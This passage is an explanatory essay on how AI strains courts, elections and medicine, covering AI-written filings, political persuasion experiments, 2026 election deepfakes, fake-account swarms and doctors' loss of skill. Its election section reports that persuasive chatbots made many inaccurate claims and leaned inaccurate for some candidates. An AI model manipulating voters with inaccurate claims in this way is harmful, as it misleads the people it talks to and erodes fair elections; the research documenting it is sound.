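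More than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*), although interim guidance bars them from drafting opinions with it. Some California judges are testing an AI clerk called Learned Hand. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports fears that an error could send the wrong person to prison. A faster docket alone would not justify that risk, so courts will probably find AI more useful for sorting documents than for deciding cases.

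### Fees, identity checks and limits

Institutions could instead replace the lost effort with another barrier, such as a fee. Federal courts already charge $405 to file a civil case, about twice the typical state fee, and the number of cases rose anyway. Suppose writing a complaint used to take 40 hours and now takes four. For someone who values an hour at $20, the time required has fallen in value from $800 to $80, so the court would have to raise its fee by $720 to restore the old barrier. That would be much harder on poor people, who may have had 40 hours to spare but not $720. Courts can waive fees for them, but then someone has to check the waiver applications.

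A refundable deposit would be fairer in some settings. In the bug-bounty example, a $20 deposit that people lose if their report is wrong would turn the careless reporter's average gain of $10 into a loss of almost $10. The careful researcher would still expect to earn $490. But a deposit works less well in court, where an honest person can't easily predict whether a claim will succeed.

Bans and limits on the number of submissions work only if an institution knows who is submitting. A court can fine a lawyer by name, while curl's maintainers could only ban an account. Checking identities would make bans effective, but it would also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a flaw in their company's software.

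Rejecting everything that looks AI-written may be the least fair option. Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged writing by people whose first language isn't English. In another study, paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. A dishonest filer could therefore avoid detection by rewording a chatbot's draft, while an immigrant who wrote every word could be flagged. Detectors also don't check whether the claims in a text are true.

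Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that members of a new group of judges who study AI want courts to manage cases better, not restrict access for people without lawyers. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main federal judges, or creating a lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. Courts could begin the first change with the judges they already have, but a new federal court would need an act of Congress, and people would keep filing lawsuits while Congress debated it.

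## Elections and public opinion

Voters have some protection from very persuasive AI because, unlike a judge who has to read what both sides file, they can ignore a leaflet, switch off an advert or stop talking to a chatbot. In experiments, chatbots now change political opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. But there is little evidence that AI-generated adverts changed any result in the American elections of November 2026, even though campaigns spent heavily on them.

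### What a conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

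More capable models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to frontier models would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI from hostile users.

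Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring, and none from interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Their British study is probably the better guide on interaction because it was so large.

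The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Each conversation therefore contained nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

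*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders who could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
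|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt lied to had almost nothing to do with how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

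In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. A conversation in the week before an election should therefore matter much more than one held months earlier.

### From opinions to votes

People change their minds about candidates less easily than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who opposed the model's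 candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that chatting with the pro-Harris model for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. The effect in Massachusetts was more than 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions on the subject. Across countries and models, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

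David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift in the American election experiment was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. However, the experiment measured support for a candidate on a 100-point scale, so its result can't be compared directly with a change in votes. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for Trump, and only people who were nearly undecided are likely to switch.

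The number of voters a campaign message reaches matters at least as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose a state has 4 million voters, and a campaign's chatbot changes the votes of 2% of the people who use it. If 3% of voters use the chatbot, the campaign gains 2,400 votes. A television advert that changes the votes of only 0.2% of its viewers but reaches 80% of voters gains 6,400.

Getting people to talk to a political chatbot is hard. The participants in these studies were paid, and many gave the AI their full attention for ten minutes or more with no rival message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. But it finds that traditional methods are much easier to scale up, and concludes that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial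 threat to democracies.

Rival campaigns can also use the same tools, and if each gains 2,400 votes from its chatbots, the result doesn't change. It could change if only one side had access to the best models, or if an AI company made its models argue better for one side. The 2026 persuasion study warns that power could pass to the companies that supply persuasive AI, even if every campaign had equal access. Those companies can reach an audience more easily than campaigns can, because people already come to their chatbots with questions.

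### The American elections of November 2026

The best-documented use of AI in these elections was in advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political adverts, used news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI to identify AI-generated adverts. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), it reports finding 33 by May and 164 by September, and says 69% of the 164 did not disclose their use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the final spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the adverts.

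These totals miss adverts whose use of AI nobody noticed. They also include adverts that AI merely enhanced, so the amount spent does not measure deception.

Some adverts showed events that never happened. In Texas, the group Citizens for Sanity posted six adverts mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. PolitiFact describes a lifelike fake of Talarico that appears to proclaim that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Talarico was among the most frequently faked candidates of the year, and he won.

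In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) also notes heavy Republican losses across the country. Republicans used AI adverts most, but their losses are weak evidence about whether the adverts worked. Talarico might have won by more without them, and an effect of one percentage point would be impossible to see in a single result. To measure it, researchers would have to show the adverts to some randomly chosen voters and not to others.

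Polls can't settle the matter either. *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) relies on voters' own accounts. Voters can report being fooled only after learning that an advert was fake, so those who are still fooled would answer no.

A fake does the most damage when there is no time to correct it before the vote, because elections are rarely repeated. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The law barred Slovak media from covering the campaign at the time, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party came second, but nobody has shown that the recording made it lose.

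### Accounts that imitate a crowd

AI can also make an opinion look more popular than it is. Suppose 30 residents comment on a plan for a new school on a town's online forum, and 18 of them support it. If someone adds 15 AI-run accounts that oppose the plan, support appears to fall from 60% to 40%. This could turn residents against the plan even if no account makes a convincing argument, because people may go along with what they take to be the majority. The persuasion experiments don't measure this effect, since each participant talked to a single persuader.

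*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, warns of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the communities they join. The team, which includes Bostrom and some of the researchers behind the persuasion experiments, doesn't consider harm to democracy inevitable.

The operations documented so far are simpler. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who says legitimate outlets published some of this work. People ran this operation and used AI to write the copy.

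Schroeder, the lead author of the *Science* warning, also co-wrote *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026), which finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, although the necessary technology is improving and becoming easier to get. The paper is particularly concerned about conflict-affected parts of Africa. Models have less training data in many African languages, which may make fake accounts there less convincing but also harder to detect automatically.

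Identity checks would make such swarms harder to build, but they would also endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

### True recordings dismissed as fake

If voters know that anyone can fake a video, a politician caught on camera can claim that the real video is fake. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry that voters will believe fakes and that they will start to doubt what is real.

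Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true story as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports of a scandal but mostly failed against video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became common, so the tactic may now work better against video.

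In the Brennan Center tests that Ahmed describes, most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the content themselves. A much better detector would still label many genuine recordings as fake if most recordings were genuine. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 political recordings are fake, and a detector correctly judges 90% of the fake recordings and 90% of the genuine ones. It would flag 45 fake recordings and 95 genuine ones. About two thirds of the flagged recordings would therefore be genuine, and politicians could use the detector's result as an excuse to dismiss them.

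A secure record of where and when a recording was made could help honest witnesses. But it would take years for all cameras, phones and websites to support such records, and people could still dismiss recordings from older phones.

### A few AI systems as sources of news

Few people say they rely on AI for political news. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions to chatbots are factual, such as when the election is, and relatively few people ask whom to vote for.

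Many more people come across AI answers about elections than seek them out. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey by political consultants in which only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but about 40% had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine.

An audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that the answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly accurate, at about 92% to 95%. The 8% in the Pew survey represent about 21 million people. If each asked one such question, between 1 million and 1.7 million would get a wrong answer at those rates. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so some of the people most likely to be misled already find official information harder to use.

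AI answers about the news in general seem to be worse. In a 2025 study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers they checked.

Relying on a few AI systems also makes their mistakes more dangerous. If ten newspapers each have a 5% chance of misreporting a registration deadline, most readers will see the right date, and somebody will probably notice the mistake. If everyone instead asks one AI system with the same error rate, there is a 5% chance that they all get the wrong date. The AI company can correct the answer quickly once it learns of the mistake. But Bode and Groome describe a large gap in communication between AI companies and election officials, who can't correct a chatbot's answers themselves.

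Campaigns have noticed this shared weak point. The left-wing group Run for Something has a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them, according to Xinhua. A right-wing group studies which sources the models cite most. Much of this is ordinary publicity, but a hostile government could use the same methods to plant false stories where AI systems are likely to find them.

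### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Persuasive chatbots can also make people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims to be true, so a model can be both persuasive and accurate.

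This effect faded less than the changes in political opinion, perhaps because someone who learns that a key piece of evidence is false has less reason to return to the old belief. Ahmed reports that popular chatbots also consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about American elections in 2026. But committed believers may not choose to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them, and other research shows that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

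### Is the information sector the most vulnerable?

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked the information sector first, partly because of disinformation. They are probably right about its exposure, because AI-generated material can reach almost anyone with a phone, including people who never use a chatbot, and millions of people get answers from the same few AI systems.

The evidence on sensitivity is weaker. Opinions about candidates move by only a few points even under favourable conditions, most of the change fades within months, and no study has shown that AI decided an election. Voters also have other sources of information and existing loyalties, a kind of coping capacity that the experts' ratings did not include. On present evidence, AI can break into a company's network more reliably than it can change an election result.

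The sector also includes telecommunications and data processing, which depend on software and encryption, so its rank could be justified even if voters prove hard to persuade. A gradual loss of trust would also be hard to detect in experiments that last less than a year. If people stopped believing accurate reports as well as false ones, this would harm everyone who depends on fair elections or honest government, and publishing more corrections would do little to restore their trust.

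## Medicine and the loss of skills that AI replaces

AI can make patients more vulnerable even when nobody uses it to deceive or attack them. Suppose a doctor finds 70 of every 100 tumours by herself and 80 with an AI tool. After some years with the tool, she finds only 60 without it. Her patients still benefit when the tool works, but when it doesn't, she misses ten more tumours in every 100 than she did before she started using it. Her hospital has become less able to cope without the tool, and nobody has noticed. There is good evidence that AI helps doctors find cancer, but much weaker evidence that they lose skill by using it.

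### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated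 and less focused when they work without it.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived. The centres could then take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come in.

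Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. They may have relied on the tool so much that it didn't help them, but it is at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are often larger, so a less attentive doctor might still notice them while missing the small ones.

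### A trial that took the AI away

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
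|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards. But by the last phase, the less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

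The two studies also measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. That would be good news for a hospital that wants to give up AI, but it doesn't help much in an outage, when doctors suddenly have to work without it.

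In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

### Mammograms in Sweden

The evidence of benefit is stronger. In Sweden's breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan.

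Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they did not raise more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed the remaining cancers, called "interval cancers", between screenings. According to Sánchez, AI also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

The benefit to women's health may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or test whether the radiologists became worse at reading scans without AI.

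### How much downtime would cancel the gain

Combining the two kinds of evidence shows when a loss of skill would matter. Suppose that AI is unavailable for a share *u* of screenings, and that radiologists' unaided detection has fallen by *L* percentage points. They find 80.5% of cancers with AI and (73.8 − *L*)% without it. On average, they do no better than before AI when

*u* = 6.7 / (6.7 + *L*)

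where 6.7 is the gain from AI in percentage points.

| Loss of unaided skill | Cancers found without AI | Downtime that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points, as in Poland | 67.8% | 53%, or 193 days a year |
| 15.6 points, the same proportion as in Poland | 58.2% | 30%, or 110 days |
| 30 points | 43.8% | 18%, or 67 days |
| 73.8 points, a total loss | 0% | 8%, or 30 days |

If AI is unavailable for less than about 8% of mammography screenings, the gain from using it outweighs any loss of skill, even if radiologists can't find any cancers without it. Fading skills are therefore a poor reason to reject AI for mammography.

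The calculation assumes that outages happen at random, that every missed cancer does equal harm, and that a hospital without AI still has enough radiologists to read each scan twice. The last assumption may be the weakest. If a hospital used the 44% saving to employ fewer radiologists, those who remained could double-read only 56% of the usual number of scans during an outage. Women can wait a few days for their results, but a long outage would create a serious backlog, and training a new radiologist takes years. Many hospitals already have too few radiologists. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, cite a shortage in Norway and across Europe as a reason to consider replacing one of the two readers with AI.

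The calculation also treats AI as either working or switched off, but AI can be wrong while it appears to work. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. The Swedish result includes the effect of AI's mistakes during the trial, but the radiologists who had to catch them had presumably learned to read scans without AI. Future radiologists may not have that training.

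The case for AI is weaker in colonoscopy because the gain is less certain. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI adds that much and the loss of skill is 6 points, AI would have to be unavailable more than 57% of the time to do more harm than good. But if experienced doctors gain nothing from AI, as in Norway, any loss of skill leaves their patients worse off on average.

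### Two outages and what people fell back on

Recent outages have been far too short to reach these thresholds. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, disrupted hundreds of companies for some 15 hours, or 0.2% of a year, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025). AWS says its engineers had identified the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the missing address information by 2:25 a.m., but the fault had caused a chain of failures in other services that lasted into the afternoon.

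The AWS outage is believed to have affected at least ten sites of Britain's National Health Service, where staff went back to paper records (Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites*, 2025). Tufts Medicine in Boston, which had moved all its digital systems to AWS, had slowdowns but said that care was never compromised (Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected*). Paper is a good substitute for a database because nurses can still keep records by hand, but it would not help a radiologist who could no longer spot a tumour without AI.

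SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that the same fault cut off users of ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. A hospital with two AI suppliers may therefore lose both at once, as banks can when they share technology suppliers. If two tools are each unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each tool's downtime comes from a cloud service they share, both are down together for about 44 hours a year.

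AI services also fail by themselves. On 29 September 2026, errors affected Anthropic's chatbot, its programming tool and the API that other companies use to build on its models. *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), on Claude's status page, shows that most services recovered within an hour, though some messages may have been lost. Programmers could wait or switch to another company's model, and those who still had the skills could write the code themselves.

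Cyberattacks can cause much longer outages. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, Ireland's health service took about four months to restore its computers. One such attack every ten years would make AI unavailable about 3% of the time, which is below the 8% threshold, but patients who needed a diagnosis during those four months could still be worse off.

Hospitals may also have to switch off a faulty tool themselves. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some now plan how to shut a tool off before they introduce it. These plans depend on doctors being able to work without the tool.

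### Engineers and accountants

Programmers who use AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need most to check an AI's work.

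The same article describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their case is closer to what hospitals fear, because the accountants presumably once knew how to do the work.

The effect of AI on people's skills seems to depend heavily on how they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that engineers in the Anthropic experiment who used the assistant to understand the code tended to keep learning, while those who handed over the work tended not to. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to AI raised scores on a later test without AI, mostly among people who had asked it to explain concepts. But participants in both experiments chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener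 to learn.

An experiment with schoolchildren avoids this problem because it compared two versions of the tool. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Bastani and colleagues found that pupils with unrestricted AI did better than a control group in mathematics practice but worse once they had to work alone. The version designed as a tutor, which guided pupils through the problems, largely avoided this harm.

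Supervisors may not notice when someone has stopped learning. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period of AI assistance. Predictions based on how well people did with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. So a hospital that wants to know how its doctors would perform in an AI outage has to test them without AI.

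### What pilots' practice suggests

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. Autopilots do most of the flying, but they can disconnect when conditions are already difficult. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died.

The American aviation regulator advises pilots to fly by hand regularly so that they don't lose the skill. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, want trainee doctors to handle some cases without AI for the same reason, according to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). They argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason through a case may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to.

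Studies of pilots partly support the advice. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to practise, and a precise approach in a simulator doesn't prove that hand flying prevents accidents.

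Practice also has to cover the right skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Looking for adenomas is probably more like this mental work than like handling the controls.

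The Polish doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if AI caused their detection rate to fall, regular practice was not enough to prevent it. The cause might then be inattention more than lost skill, and hospitals might do better to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's output. That is easy with a mammogram, though it takes up some of the time AI saves. It is harder in a colonoscopy, where the AI analyses the same live video the doctor is watching.

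Some skills may not be worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. But these surgeons still have the skill to use keyhole instruments, whereas a doctor who depends on an AI model may lack the skill to do the work when the model fails.
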